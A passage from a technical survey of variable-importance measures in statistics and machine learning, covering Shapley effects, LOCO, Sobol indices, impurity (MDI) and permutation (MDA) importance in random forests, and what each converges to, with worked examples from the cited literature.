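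A feature's Shapley effect can be large even when its own contribution is tiny. Cho and Joseph consider Y = X₁ + X₂ + 0.001X₃, where X₃ has correlation 0.9 with X₁, and X₂ is independent of both. The Shapley effect of X₃ is 0.2028, about a fifth of the total. The effect can also be small for a useful feature. With 100 exact copies, each gets only 0.01, although any one of them predicts as well as all 100. Verdinelli and Wasserman add that the Shapley effect averages over many subsets of features that make poor models, and that a particular value is hard to interpret. These objections seem strong if the aim is to learn which features m depends on. But dividing shared information requires some rule, and the Shapley rule at least treats exact copies equally.

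With two features, proportional marginal effects instead share the explained variance in proportion to the features' total indices. In the running example these are 0.19 and 0, so X₁ gets all the credit. The same happens at every correlation strictly between −1 and 1. If X₁ and X₂ are exact copies, both total indices are zero, and by convention the rule gives each feature ½. This jump reflects the lack of identifiability between exact copies.

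The marginal total index also gives (1, 0), but it depends on m at combinations of features that seldom occur, so an estimate relies on how the fitted model extrapolates. In the example, X₁ − X₂ has variance 0.2 in the data and 2 when the features vary independently, which makes the typical gap between them about three times as large. Verdinelli and Wasserman study a rescaled version of this index and call the correction for correlation a "Faustian bargain" because it introduces bias from extrapolation. In their simulations, the corrected estimate was much too small when one feature was nearly a quadratic function of another.

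They recommend a modified LOCO instead, which divides the score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. This gives 0.19/0.19 = 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. In a linear model the result is the squared coefficient, but in nonlinear models correlation between features can still distort it.

### Why none of the scores is causal

All four scores depend only on the joint distribution of the features and the response, and different causal mechanisms can produce the same distribution. In the running example, X₂ may cause X₁, which causes Y. Raising X₂ by one unit then raises Y by 0.9 on average. Or X₁ may cause both X₂ and Y, in which case raising X₁ changes Y but raising X₂ does not. Or Y may be a disease that causes the symptom X₁, which then affects X₂, so changing either feature does not affect the disease. The scores are identical in all three cases, and the analyst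 needs an experiment or further assumptions about the mechanism to choose between them.

Importance scores also depend on which other variables were measured. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026) found in credit records that the percentage of a borrower's accounts with a balance looked significantly important when it was the only feature, but the interval for its importance included zero once they added other features. They derive bounds on the importance a feature would have if the missing variables were available, but the analyst has to supply a limit on how much those variables could matter.

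The same choice of estimand arises when the response is a causal effect, such as the benefit of a drug. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) distinguishes "keep-one-in" scores, based on one feature alone, from "leave-one-out" scores. A high score for age would mean that age helps to predict who benefits, not that ageing causes the benefit.

### Confidence intervals with any learning method

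When the estimand is a property of the data distribution, a fitted model is only a means of estimating it, so the analyst can use any learning method that predicts well enough. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define a feature's importance as the predictive performance of the best possible model with all the features minus that of the best possible model without that feature. Performance can be measured by classification accuracy, for example, or by R², the share of the response's variance that a model explains. With R², this difference is the total Sobol index as a share of the variance of Y.

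For this estimand, consistent prediction is enough to make the importance score consistent. If the models with and without feature j each converge in average squared error to the best possible model using the same features, the difference between their errors on new cases converges to the true importance. A confidence interval also requires the errors of the fitted models to be small compared with the sampling error.

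Because the regression function m minimises expected squared error, a model whose root-mean-square distance from m is δ has an expected squared error only δ² above the minimum. The sampling error of an average over n cases is of order 1/√n. The fitted model's error is negligible by comparison if δ² shrinks faster than 1/√n, so δ need only shrink faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 cases, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and 1/√n is 0.01. The model trained without the feature must meet the same condition.

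For squared error, the calculation works as follows.

1. Divide the data into, say, five parts.
2. Train both models on four of the parts.
3. For each case in the remaining part, subtract the squared error of the full model from that of the model without feature j.
4. Repeat until every part has served as the test set. The average difference is the estimate, and the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n is its standard error.

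This rotation, called cross-fitting, lets the analyst use very flexible models without limiting their complexity. Suppose the noise in the running example is Gaussian with variance 1 and both models are close to the best possible. The differences for X₁ then have mean 0.19 and standard deviation 0.91, so 1,000 cases give a 95% interval of about 0.19 ± 0.06.

For R², accuracy and several other common measures, Williamson and colleagues prove that the simple difference needs no correction for bias. More complicated measures, such as the average outcome if a drug were given according to a treatment rule, do need one. *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance* (2024) describes how to construct these corrections from the influence function, which measures how much a small change in the data distribution at one point shifts the quantity being estimated.

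The rate condition is still hard to meet. The best rate for Lipschitz functions, n^(−2/(2+p)), is faster than 1/√n only when there is one feature. Verdinelli and Wasserman state the general requirement as smoothness greater than p/2, so with ten features, m must have roughly five derivatives or more. Simpler structure can also help, as in Schmidt-Hieber's theorem for deep networks.

Verdinelli and Wasserman also found that standard forests can underestimate LOCO. In their simulation, the response was linear in 21 correlated features, and the bias grew with the correlation. Three widely used R packages had the same problem. Verdinelli and Wasserman's remedy was to fit a linear regression first and then a forest to its residuals, which suits cases where the true relationship is linear. An interval built from the uncorrected forest could be narrow and still miss the true importance.

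### When the true importance is zero

Inference is hardest when a feature has no importance, which is often what the analyst most wants to test. The best model with X₂ and the best model without it are then the same function, so their errors are equal on every case and the differences have a standard deviation of zero. The two fitted models still differ slightly, and the estimate consists mostly of their second-order error. This error does not generally follow the normal distribution that the interval is based on, so a nominal 95% interval can have the wrong coverage.

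Williamson and colleagues avoid the problem by evaluating the two models on separate halves of the data. The two average errors then vary independently, and their difference is approximately normal even when the true importance is zero. Splitting the data makes the estimate less precise, and for X₁ with 1,000 cases, the standard error rises from about 0.03 to about 0.10. They also suggest testing whether the importance exceeds a chosen threshold, because in a large enough sample even a trivial importance becomes statistically significant.

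Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer to widen the ordinary interval by a multiple of 1/√n, though they call all such remedies ad hoc. In 2023 they knew of no interval that had correct coverage everywhere and also shrank like 1/n when the true value is zero and like 1/√n otherwise.

### The deployed model

A rejected loan applicant could object that refitting measures the data and not the bank's model. Suppose the bank's model ignores X₁ and predicts 0.9X₂. The total index for the population gives X₂ a score of 0, although the bank's predictions depend only on X₂. The objection is correct for someone auditing the bank, and a larger sample would not resolve it.

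Williamson and colleagues reply that, for scientific questions, a highly predictive feature can look unimportant merely because one algorithm makes little use of it. The bank's model makes little use of X₁, so a score based on its predictions alone could make X₁ look unimportant even though it is the better predictor.

LOCO intervals do not all estimate the same quantity. Ewald and colleagues point out that the intervals proposed in 2016 concern models fitted to one training set, whereas those of Williamson and colleagues are not tied to a single one. Even the 2016 intervals compare the fitted model with a refitted one, so they do not describe the deployed model by itself.

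An auditor can instead keep the formulas and replace m with the deployed model. For the bank's model, the marginal total index is 0 for X₁ and 0.81 for X₂, which correctly describes how the model's predictions respond to each feature. The auditor needs a sample of applicants and the ability to query the model, but does not have to estimate m or retrain anything.

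## When impurity importance in a forest converges to a meaningful quantity

Forest software commonly reports MDI because the algorithm already computes the necessary numbers while growing the trees. But MDI is defined by a calculation, without a specified estimand, so statisticians have had to work out afterwards which population quantity it approaches, if any. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, gave the first convergence proof for trees grown by Breiman's rule, under the assumption that features are independent and do not interact.

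### Adding up the cuts

A feature's MDI in one tree is the sum of the drops in variance from all cuts on that feature, each multiplied by the share of training cases that reach the cut's node. Its MDI in a forest is the average over trees.

The four cases from the earlier example have responses 1, 3, 9 and 11, with variance 17. The tree first splits on x₁ between the second and third cases, which lowers the variance within each node to 1 and gives x₁ an importance of 16. It then splits the right-hand node on x₂, separating 9 from 11. This lowers the variance in that node from 1 to 0, but the node holds only half the cases, so x₂ has an importance of 0.5. The left-hand node holds the other half and still has variance 1, which leaves 0.5 unexplained. The two importances and the unexplained variance add up to the original 17.

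Scornet proves that this balance holds for any tree and any data set:

variance of Y = sum of all MDI scores + average variance left within the leaves.

Impurity importance credits each cut's reduction in within-node variance to the feature used for the cut, so a tree's scores sum to its total reduction in variance. Dividing this sum by the variance of Y gives the tree's R² on its training data.

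### Noise in fully grown trees

A fully grown tree has one case per leaf, so no variance remains within the leaves and the tree's importance scores add up to the whole variance of Y, including the noise. As the sample grows, the sum approaches Var(m(X)) + σ², where σ² is the noise variance. If the signal and the noise each have variance 1, the scores add up to about 2, and half of that total comes from fitting noise. A larger sample does not help, because a fully grown tree fits the new noise too. Scornet concludes that nobody should compute MDI from fully grown trees.

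Noise inflates some scores more than others. *Just add noise* (2026) considers an additive response that depends on one continuous and one binary feature, independent of each other. The binary feature has only one possible cut, and the drop in impurity from making that cut at the root converges to the variance of the feature's own component. Suppose that each component has variance 0.5 and the noise has variance 1. If a fully grown tree cuts the binary feature at the root, it can never cut it again, so that feature scores about 0.5 and the continuous one gets the remaining 1.5. The continuous feature therefore scores about three times as high, although both features contribute equally to the signal.

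### The additive case

Scornet's positive theorem makes the same assumptions about the data as the 2014 consistency theorem: m is additive with continuous components mⱼ, the features are independent and uniform, and the noise is Gaussian. Each tree stops after k levels of cuts. For any tolerance there is a depth K such that, for every fixed k above K, all the MDI scores come within the tolerance of their targets with high probability once the sample is large enough. The target for feature j is

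Var(mⱼ(Xⱼ)),

the variance of its own component. This is a natural estimand, because without interactions or dependence, the variance a feature explains alone, its total Sobol index, its marginal total index and its Shapley effect all equal this number.

The proof uses additivity and independence in the same step. Independent features remain independent inside any box, so the variance of the additive function m in the box is the sum of the variances of its components. A cut on x₁ narrows the range of x₁ without changing the variance of the other components, so the whole decrease comes from the variance of m₁. The balance therefore holds for each feature separately, and the MDI of feature j is Var(mⱼ(Xⱼ)) minus the variance of mⱼ that remains within the leaves.

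Scornet uses the 2014 theorem, which requires the components to be continuous, to show that this remainder vanishes as trees deepen. The limit on depth keeps the number of boxes in the tree bounded as the sample grows. Each box that matters therefore contains more and more cases, and the variances measured in the sample approach the true ones.

For example, when m(x) = 2x₁ + x₂, the best cut is always at the middle of a node's range. The first cut on x₁ removes 1/4 of a unit of variance, the next round of cuts on x₁ removes 1/16, and the one after that 1/64. The series adds up to 1/3, which is the variance of 2X₁. The corresponding series for x₂ adds up to 1/12. Cuts on x₂ do not affect the score of x₁, because they spread the same cases over more nodes without changing the total.

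In this setting, the importance computed from a single deep enough tree converges to the right limit, and averaging many trees only makes the estimate less variable. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so an analyst with 1,000 cases cannot use it to decide how deep the trees should be.

### Interaction between features

Scornet's multiplicative model shows that, without additivity, a feature's importance can depend on the order of the cuts. Take m(x) = 4x₁x₂, where the two features are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. Its variance is 7/9. The function is symmetric in the two features, so a tree may cut either first. Suppose it cuts x₁ in the middle, which reduces the variance by 1/4 and adds that amount to the importance of x₁. The slope in x₂ is now three times as steep, on average, in the upper half as in the lower half. If the tree next cuts x₂ in the middle of both halves, the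 importance of x₂ increases by 5/16.

A tree that cuts on x₂ first reaches the same four boxes with the scores reversed. If the two trees then make the same cuts, their scores for x₁ differ by 1/16 at any depth and sample size. The sum of the scores still converges to 7/9. The proof for additive functions does not apply here because a cut on x₁ changes how much variance a later cut on x₂ can remove.

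Averaging over a forest whose trees split first on each feature equally often can restore the symmetry and give both features an importance of 7/18. This value differs from both the variance either feature explains alone, 1/3, and its total Sobol index, 4/9.

### Dependence between features

Now let Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + noise, where each feature is uniform between 0 and 1 and X₃ is independent of the other two. X₁ and X₂ are either both below ½ or both above it, and they are independent within each half, so their correlation is 0.75. A cut on x₁ at ½ also separates the low values of x₂ from the high ones, and x₁ is credited with the full impurity decrease of 1/4. Further cuts within the halves add 1/48 to the importance of each of these two features.

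| Feature | Tree that cuts x₁ first | Tree that cuts x₂ first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.271 | 0.021 | 0.146 |
| X₂ | 0.021 | 0.271 | 0.146 |
| X₃ | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

All three features have the same coefficient, yet the score of X₁ varies thirteenfold between equally good trees. For versions of this model with correlations from 0 to 0.999, Scornet proves that the scores of X₁ and X₂ have a definite limit only when added together. He recommends averaging over many shallow trees, which balances the two scores but leaves each almost twice as high as that of X₃. If X₁ and X₂ were negatively correlated, their scores would shrink instead.

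### What the average over trees estimates

A result that Louppe published with three co-authors in 2013, and extended in his thesis, identifies the average exactly for an idealised forest. The features are categorical. Each node picks one at random from those not yet used on its path and makes a branch for every category, and the tree continues until it has used all the features. With unlimited data and trees, and with variance as the impurity, the MDI of feature j is

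Σ [k!(p − k − 1)!/p!] · [V(B and j) − V(B)],

where the sum runs over every set B of other features, k is the size of B, and V is explained variance. This is the Shapley effect, an average over all orders of the features.

In such a forest, a feature that adds nothing to any set of the others scores zero, and removing it changes no other score. Adding a copy of an informative feature does change the scores. In the earlier example with two coin flips, whichever flip completes the pair gets the credit, so each gets half. If the table also contains a copy of the first flip, the second flip completes the pair in two thirds of the orders, so its share rises to 2/3, and the first flip and its copy get 1/6 each.

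Forests used in practice cut on the best of mtry randomly chosen candidate features at each node, so the limit of the importance depends on mtry. In the earlier example, the cheaper test X₂ is correlated with the laboratory measurement X₁ but absent from the formula for Y. At the root, the best cut on X₁ removes 0.64 of the variance and the best cut on X₂ removes 0.52. If both features are candidates at every node, a tree grown on unlimited data always cuts on X₁, and the importance of X₂ is zero. If each node has one random candidate, half the trees can only cut on X₂ at the root, and that cut alone adds 0.52 to its importance in those trees. With many features and the default mtry of p/3, any given feature is missing from the candidates at about two thirds of the nodes.

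Louppe measured the effect on a problem with a fully known distribution, in which seven on-off lights display a digit from 0 to 9. The lights' scores always added up to 3.32 bits, the entropy of the digit. With one random candidate per node, the first light scored 0.41 and the seventh 0.37. With all seven as candidates, their order reversed, because the first fell to 0.31 and the seventh stayed at 0.37. Analysts usually tune mtry for accuracy, which also changes what MDI estimates. *Null importance* (2026) similarly concludes that MDI has no single population target and can be positive for a feature that is irrelevant once the others are known.

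### Features with many categories

Louppe also repeated an experiment by Carolin Strobl and colleagues with 120 cases, a coin-flip response and five features unrelated to it. One feature was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. All five should score zero, but their scores added up to the full 1 bit of entropy in the response. The continuous feature and the one with 20 categories each scored nearly three times as high as the binary one.

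Strobl and colleagues attributed the bias toward features with more possible cuts to selection, because these features have more chances to produce a good cut by luck. Selection cannot be the whole cause, because Louppe found the same pattern when the algorithm picked features at random. The other cause is estimation error in small nodes. For an unrelated feature with c categories and a yes-or-no response, the estimated information in a node of N cases averages about (c − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. With 100 cases, the average is 0.007 bits for 2 categories and 0.137 bits for 20, and it grows as the nodes shrink.

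Shallow trees avoid most of the error. Louppe made the binary feature weakly predictive, with the response positive in 40% of cases in one category and 60% in the other. Its importance was nearly six times that of the irrelevant features in trees with a single cut, but lower than theirs in deep trees.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, turned this pattern into a bound. If the noise features are independent of each other and of the relevant features, their expected total MDI is at most

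C · d · log(np)/m,

where d is the maximum depth, m is the minimum number of cases in a leaf, and C is a constant. For a given depth, doubling the leaf size halves the bound. Li and colleagues expect the total to be very small once m exceeds about √n, even with many features.

### What the corrections repair

Analysts who want to keep deep trees can correct the score instead. Li and colleagues start from an equivalent formula for MDI. As a case moves down the tree, the mean response of its node changes at each cut. The sum of the changes at cuts on feature j is that feature's contribution to the case's prediction. The feature's MDI is the average, over training cases, of this contribution multiplied by the case's response. In the tree with four cases, the contributions of x₁ are −4, −4, 4 and 4, so its MDI is (−4 − 12 + 36 + 44)/4 = 16, as before.

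The bias arises because the same responses determine both the contributions and the average. Li and colleagues therefore take the average over each tree's out-of-bag cases. A cut that fitted noise has no relation to their responses, so the products of its contributions and those responses tend to cancel. Recomputing the variance drops on out-of-bag cases would not produce this cancellation, because a drop can never be negative.

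They tested the correction on 1,000 simulated cases with 5 relevant features, all with few categories, and 45 noise features. They measured the chance that a relevant feature scores higher than a noise feature, which is 0.5 for random scores. For classification with fully grown trees, this chance was 0.12 for ordinary MDI, which usually ranked noise features above relevant ones, and 0.76 for the corrected score. Requiring at least 100 cases per leaf raised ordinary MDI to 0.63. In the regression version, where the noise had 100 times the variance of the signal, the corrected score reached only 0.52 with fully grown trees. A correction by Zhou and Hooker, which also uses out-of-bag cases, performed about as well as the corrected score throughout.

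Neither the bound nor these tests cover correlated features. Even with real genomic measurements, Li and colleagues shuffled the noise features to remove their correlation with the relevant ones. They leave open how to handle correlation and whether the corrected score ranks the relevant features in a sensible order. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) addresses correlation by reweighting the cases in a node separately for each candidate feature before computing the drop in impurity, but no weighting can separate two features that are exact copies.

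### Recovering interactions from the paths

MDI gives each feature a single global score, so it cannot show that two features matter only together, or for whom they matter. The paths through the trees contain some of that information. In *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2026; first circulated December 2025) prove that a method based on these paths can recover the interactions behind one person's response.

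The theorem assumes that the regression function is a constant plus a sum of terms, each nonzero only when a few features all lie on the required side of their thresholds. For example, an interaction between genes 1 and 2 might raise a patient's risk by a fixed amount if both are below certain levels. A model of this kind is necessary because, without one, whether features interact depends on the scale of the response. The product 4x₁x₂, for instance, becomes a sum after taking logarithms.

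For a given person, the method works as follows.

1. On every path in every tree, record the first cut on each feature and its direction, low or high. Ignore cuts whose drop in variance, weighted by the share of cases in the node, is below a small number ε.
2. For each candidate combination, such as "gene 1 low and gene 2 low", compute the chance that a path chosen by coin flips contains it. Multiply by 2 for each feature in the combination, since a coin flip goes the required way half the time. Keep the smallest combinations for which the result is close to 1 or above.
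3. From these, keep the combinations that appear on the person's own path in nearly every tree.

If both genes are low, the person's path continues into a region where gene 2 still matters, so the tree cuts on both. If gene 1 is high, gene 2 has no effect after the cut on gene 1, so the full combination does not appear on the path. Fully grown trees don't cause a problem here, because ε excludes cuts in very small nodes.

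Vuk and colleagues prove that, for small enough thresholds, the output equals the person's active interactions up to a chosen size, with probability approaching one. The proof requires that the features are independent and uniform, the response is bounded, and no feature belongs to two interactions. The number of relevant features stays fixed, but the number of noise features may grow as long as log p/n goes to zero. The forest must grow ever deeper trees without very lopsided cuts, try a fixed share of the features at each node, and fit each tree to the whole sample without the bootstrap.

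The theorem's formula requires ε to be below 10⁻¹⁶, even for a single interaction between two features and the most favourable constants. Vuk and colleagues used 0.01 in their simulations, so the evidence for the method at practical settings comes from the simulations, not the theorem.

The simulations used 20 features, one or two interactions of two to four features each, and forests of 500 trees fitted to 1,000 or 10,000 cases. Active interactions often appeared on nearly all of a test case's paths, and inactive ones on almost none. This separation was weaker with two interactions than with one, and stronger with more data. For interactions of four features, adding information from a case's own path sometimes made the ranking worse, because few training cases share such a long path.

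In the same simulations, TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for tree ensembles, did not separate active from inactive interactions, partly because it estimates a different quantity. If a combination raises the risk, lacking it lowers a person's prediction relative to the average, and a method that explains predictions should attribute part of that difference to the missing combination.

Vuk and colleagues also applied their method to 3,373 defendants in Florida, using a forest that predicted whether the commercial COMPAS software rated a defendant as a high risk for violent reoffending. Two defendants had the same 84% predicted probability of a high rating. The method attributed the prediction for a 23-year-old man with four prior offences to the combination of his youth and his prior offences. It attributed the prediction for a 35-year-old woman with thirteen prior offences to those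 offences alone. Both explanations are plausible, but age and the number of prior offences are unlikely to be independent, and Vuk and colleagues expect the method to perform worse as correlation increases.

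## What permutation importance converges to

Mean decrease accuracy (MDA), or permutation importance, measures how much the error rises when a feature's values are shuffled. It uses cases that the trees did not train on, which avoids one fault of MDI. But forest packages compute this rise in different ways, and Bénard and colleagues proved that the versions converge to different quantities.

### Three versions in common software

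Bénard and colleagues inspected the code of four packages, each with about half a million users in 2020, and found three definitions of MDA, all of which use squared error for regression.

The train/test version fits the forest to one sample and computes its error on a separate test sample. It then shuffles feature j in the test sample, computes the error again and takes the difference. Python's scikit-learn has only this version.

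The original Breiman–Cutler version needs no separate test sample. For each tree, it shuffles feature j among the tree's out-of-bag cases and computes the rise in that tree's error. The score is the average rise over all trees. The R packages ranger and randomForestSRC follow this definition. The older randomForest package also divides the score by the standard deviation of the rises. Bénard and colleagues question this because the standard deviation is close to zero for an irrelevant feature, so dividing by it can produce a high score.

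The Ishwaran–Kogalur version, also available in randomForestSRC, shuffles feature j separately for each tree too. But it computes the squared error for each case after averaging the predictions of all the trees that did not train on that case. The score is therefore the rise in the forest's error, not in the error of a typical tree.

The order of averaging and squaring matters. In the earlier example, where Y = X₁ + noise, suppose that every tree predicts m(x) = x₁ exactly. For a case with X₁ = 1, shuffling X₁ makes each tree predict some other case's value, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance between 1 and that value is 2 on average, and this is the value used in the Breiman–Cutler version. The Ishwaran–Kogalur version averages the predictions across trees before squaring. Because the case receives a different shuffled value in each tree, the average prediction is close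 to 0, and its squared distance from 1 is only about 1.

### The limits and their three parts

As before, let X′ be a copy of X in which an independent draw replaces feature j. Bénard and colleagues prove that the train/test and Breiman–Cutler versions both converge to

E[(m(X) − m(X′))²],

while the Ishwaran–Kogalur version converges to

E[(m(X) − E[m(X′) given the other features])²].

The theorem allows dependent features, but their density on the unit cube must lie between two positive constants. The regression function m must be continuous, and the noise must be independent of the features, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Each tree trains on aₙ cases drawn without replacement and leaves out at least a fixed share of the sample. The number of boxes must grow as slowly as in the 2014 consistency theorem for trees that stop early. As a tree grown on unlimited data gets deeper, m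 must also become nearly constant within each box. This condition holds when m is additive but can fail when features interact, unless the algorithm avoids cuts near the edges of a box and gives every feature some chance of being cut at each node. The Ishwaran–Kogalur version also requires the number of trees to grow with the sample.

To interpret the limits, Bénard and colleagues split them into parts that are never negative. The train/test and Breiman–Cutler limits are the sum of the total Sobol index, the marginal total Sobol index and a third term,

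E[(E[m(X) given the other features] − E[m(X′) given the other features])²].

The Ishwaran–Kogalur limit omits the marginal total index because averaging over trees removes the variation that this index measures. The table gives the parts for X₁ in the running example and in a second example with the same two features and m(x) = x₁x₂. The values are not divided by the variance of Y.

| Part of the score for X₁ | m(x) = x₁ | m(x) = x₁x₂ |
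|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol index | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Marginal total Sobol index | 1 | 1 |
| Third term | 0.81 | 2.43 |
| Limit of train/test and Breiman–Cutler | 2 | 3.62 |
| Limit of Ishwaran–Kogalur | 1 | 2.62 |

These values illustrate the population formulas only. Gaussian features are unbounded, so the convergence theorem does not cover them.

The third term measures how far shuffling shifts the average of m once the other features are known. In the running example, someone who knows X₂ expects X₁ to be 0.9X₂ before shuffling and 0 afterwards, so the mean squared shift is 0.81. Bénard and colleagues find no clear way to interpret the term as a measure of importance. It is zero when the features are independent, grows with dependence and can grow further with interactions. In the product example, it makes even the Ishwaran–Kogalur score larger than 1.81, the entire variance of m. If the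 two features were independent, the total index of X₁ would be 1 and its Breiman–Cutler limit 2. Correlation therefore raises the score even though it lowers how much a model would lose without X₁.

Bénard and colleagues call MDA inconsistent because its versions all converge, but to different quantities. In general, none of these is the total Sobol index, which they consider the right quantity to estimate when looking for a small set of features that predicts well. A larger sample brings each score closer to its own limit but does not reduce the gap between that limit and the total index.

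### When the versions agree

With independent features, the third term vanishes and the two Sobol indices are equal. The train/test and Breiman–Cutler versions then converge to twice the total index, and the Ishwaran–Kogalur version converges to the total index. The factor of 2 does not affect the ranking of the features.

The versions also agree up to a factor of 2 when m is additive, even if the features are dependent. The total index and the third term then add up to the marginal total index (0.19 + 0.81 = 1 in the table). For an additive function, this index is Var(mⱼ(Xⱼ)), the variance of the feature's own component. It excludes features that m does not use, and for the others it is not reduced by correlation. Bénard and colleagues therefore consider it quite relevant for listing all influential features, but it is the wrong quantity for choosing a small set.

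Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derived the population value 2Var(mⱼ(Xⱼ)) for additive functions before it was known whether the score from Breiman's forests converges to it. Their formula shows that the effect of correlation between features depends on what stays fixed as the correlation changes. If the coefficients of a linear model stay the same, the score does not change. Suppose instead that two standardised features each keep a correlation of 0.6 with a standardised response, while the correlation c between them grows. Both coefficients are 0.6/(1 + c), so each score falls from 0.72 at c = 0 to 0.22 at c = 0.8. A third feature, independent of these two and with a correlation of 0.5 with the response, scores 0.50 throughout, so it ranks below them at c = 0 and above them at c = 0.8.

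### Shuffled cases where there are no data

MDA has a separate fault in that shuffling can create cases unlike any in the training data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men.

The convergence theorem avoids this problem by assuming that data occur throughout the cube, with a density between positive constants c₁ and c₂. The density of the shuffled cases is then at most c₂², so the forest's mean squared error on them is at most c₂²/c₁ times its error on real cases, and it goes to zero as the error on real cases does. When features are strongly dependent, c₁ is tiny or zero, and a forest can predict real cases well but shuffled ones badly.

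The earlier forest with two training cases shows how this changes the score. The cases were (0, 0) with response 0 and (1, 1) with response 10, and half the trees cut on x₁ and half on x₂. Suppose the true function is 10x₁, and two test cases lie at the same points as the training cases. Swapping their x₂ values moves them to (0, 1) and (1, 0). Trees that cut on x₁ still predict correctly, but trees that cut on x₂ predict 10 instead of 0 and 0 instead of 10. The forest therefore predicts 5 for both cases, and its squared error rises from 0 to 25. Swapping the x₁ values also raises the error to 25, so the two features get equal scores. These scores correctly describe the forest, whose predictions depend on both features away from the diagonal, but not the true function, which depends only on x₁.

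Hooker and Mentch observed the same mechanism in forests trained on 200 cases, where the response was x₁ plus noise and x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁. Where there were data, the predictions depended almost entirely on x₁. In the empty corners, each tree used responses from one end of the data or the other, so the forest's predictions also depended on x₂. Neural networks' predictions there instead varied widely from one training run to the next, which also inflated the scores.

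They then simulated a linear response with ten features and 2,000 cases. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, and only the first two were correlated with each other. These five should be equally important under the additive formula. Forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2, whereas linear regression kept the correct order. Since the population limit gives the right ranking, the error must come from the fitted models. In a variant with smaller coefficients for the correlated pair, larger samples removed the pair's inflated importance when the correlation was weak and reduced it when the correlation was strong.

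One remedy is to redraw the feature from its distribution given the other features, so that the new cases remain plausible. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes transforming each feature to a Gaussian scale, predicting it from the other features, shuffling only the prediction errors and transforming the result back. If the transformed features are jointly Gaussian (a Gaussian copula), the new cases have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. On Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature problem, this method brought the scores close to their theoretical values for linear regression and neural networks, but did so less reliably for forests.

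How much unrestricted shuffling distorts the scores depends on the model. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted several models to 506 records of Boston house values. In a linear regression with interactions, one feature's score fell from about 220 to 0.72 when they restricted the shuffling. The random forest's scores changed much less. A forest averages observed responses, so it cannot predict a value outside their range, as a regression with interactions can.

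Restricted shuffling also changes the estimand to twice the total Sobol index, as in the procedure that Du and colleagues analysed. In the running example, the score of X₁ falls from 2 to 0.38. Extrapolation does not cause this drop, because the model predicts x₁ correctly everywhere. A large drop after restricting the shuffling is therefore not by itself evidence of extrapolation.

Hooker and Mentch also recommend refitting the model after dropping or shuffling the feature. On hourly bike-rental data, temperature ranked high on the ordinary out-of-bag score but low when they shuffled it and retrained the forest. They warn that an analyst who screens features with the ordinary score might keep temperature and discard the year, which could harm later predictions. As with the daily bike records, the rankings may disagree partly because the two scores estimate different quantities.

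### Removing a feature by projecting the trees

Refitting a forest for each feature is slow when there are thousands of features. Bénard and colleagues designed the Sobol-MDA to estimate the total Sobol index from a single trained forest, without shuffling feature values. For feature j, it works as follows.

1. Send each tree's training cases and out-of-bag cases down the tree again. At a cut on any other feature, a case goes left or right as usual. At a cut on feature j, it goes both ways, so it may end in several boxes.
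2. For each out-of-bag case, find the training cases that ended in exactly the same set of boxes. Their average response is the tree's new prediction. If there are none, use the sets of boxes one level higher in the tree.
3. Average the new predictions over all the trees that did not train on the case.
4. Compute the squared error of these averages, subtract the forest's ordinary out-of-bag error and divide by the variance of Y.

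Suppose a tree first cuts on x₂ at 0.5, then cuts the lower half on x₁ at 0.3 and the upper half on x₁ at 0.6. To remove x₂, the algorithm sends every case into both halves. Cases with x₁ between 0.3 and 0.6 go right in the lower half and left in the upper half, and their new prediction is the average response of the training cases in that interval. The algorithm has projected the tree's four boxes onto the x₁ axis, where their edges divide it into three intervals.

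TreeSHAP also sends a case both ways at such cuts, but it then averages the boxes' original predictions with weights that are correct only if the features are independent. The Sobol-MDA accounts for dependence by recomputing the averages from training cases that resemble the given case on the remaining features.

The computing time does not grow with the number of features, because a case in a balanced tree passes through only about log n splits, and removing a feature that none of those splits use does not change the case's prediction. A forest of M trees takes time of order Mn(log n)³, whereas refitting the forest for each of p features takes time of order Mp²n(log n)².

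Bénard and colleagues prove that the Sobol-MDA converges in probability to the total Sobol index, even with interactions and dependent features. The density must again be positive throughout the cube. Each cut must leave at least a small fixed share of the cases on each side, and at each node there must be a small chance that the cut is chosen using only one randomly drawn feature. They regard these changes to the algorithm as mild, but the limit on tree size is much stricter. Projecting a tree with tₙ boxes can produce up to 2^(tₙ) boxes, so the theorem requires 2^(tₙ)(log aₙ)⁹/aₙ to go to zero. The number of boxes in the tree must therefore grow more slowly than the base-2 logarithm of aₙ, which is about 20 for a million cases. Trees in practice are far larger, and the evidence that the method works for them comes from experiments.

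In one simulation with 3,000 cases, the response was 1.5X₁X₂ plus noise when X₃ was positive and X₄X₅ plus noise when it was negative. The correlation was 0.9 between X₁ and X₂ and 0.6 between X₄ and X₅. As a share of the response's variance, the total index is 0.07 each for X₁ and X₂ and 0.10 each for X₄ and X₅, since a more strongly correlated feature is easier to replace. The Sobol-MDA gave 0.05 and 0.08, which are slightly low but in the right order. Half the Breiman–Cutler limit is 0.64 for the first pair and 0.21 for the second. The forest's estimates, about 0.24 and 0.10, reverse the correct order and are far below these values. Bénard and colleagues attribute much of this shortfall to regions without data, so extrapolation can lower a score as well as raise it.

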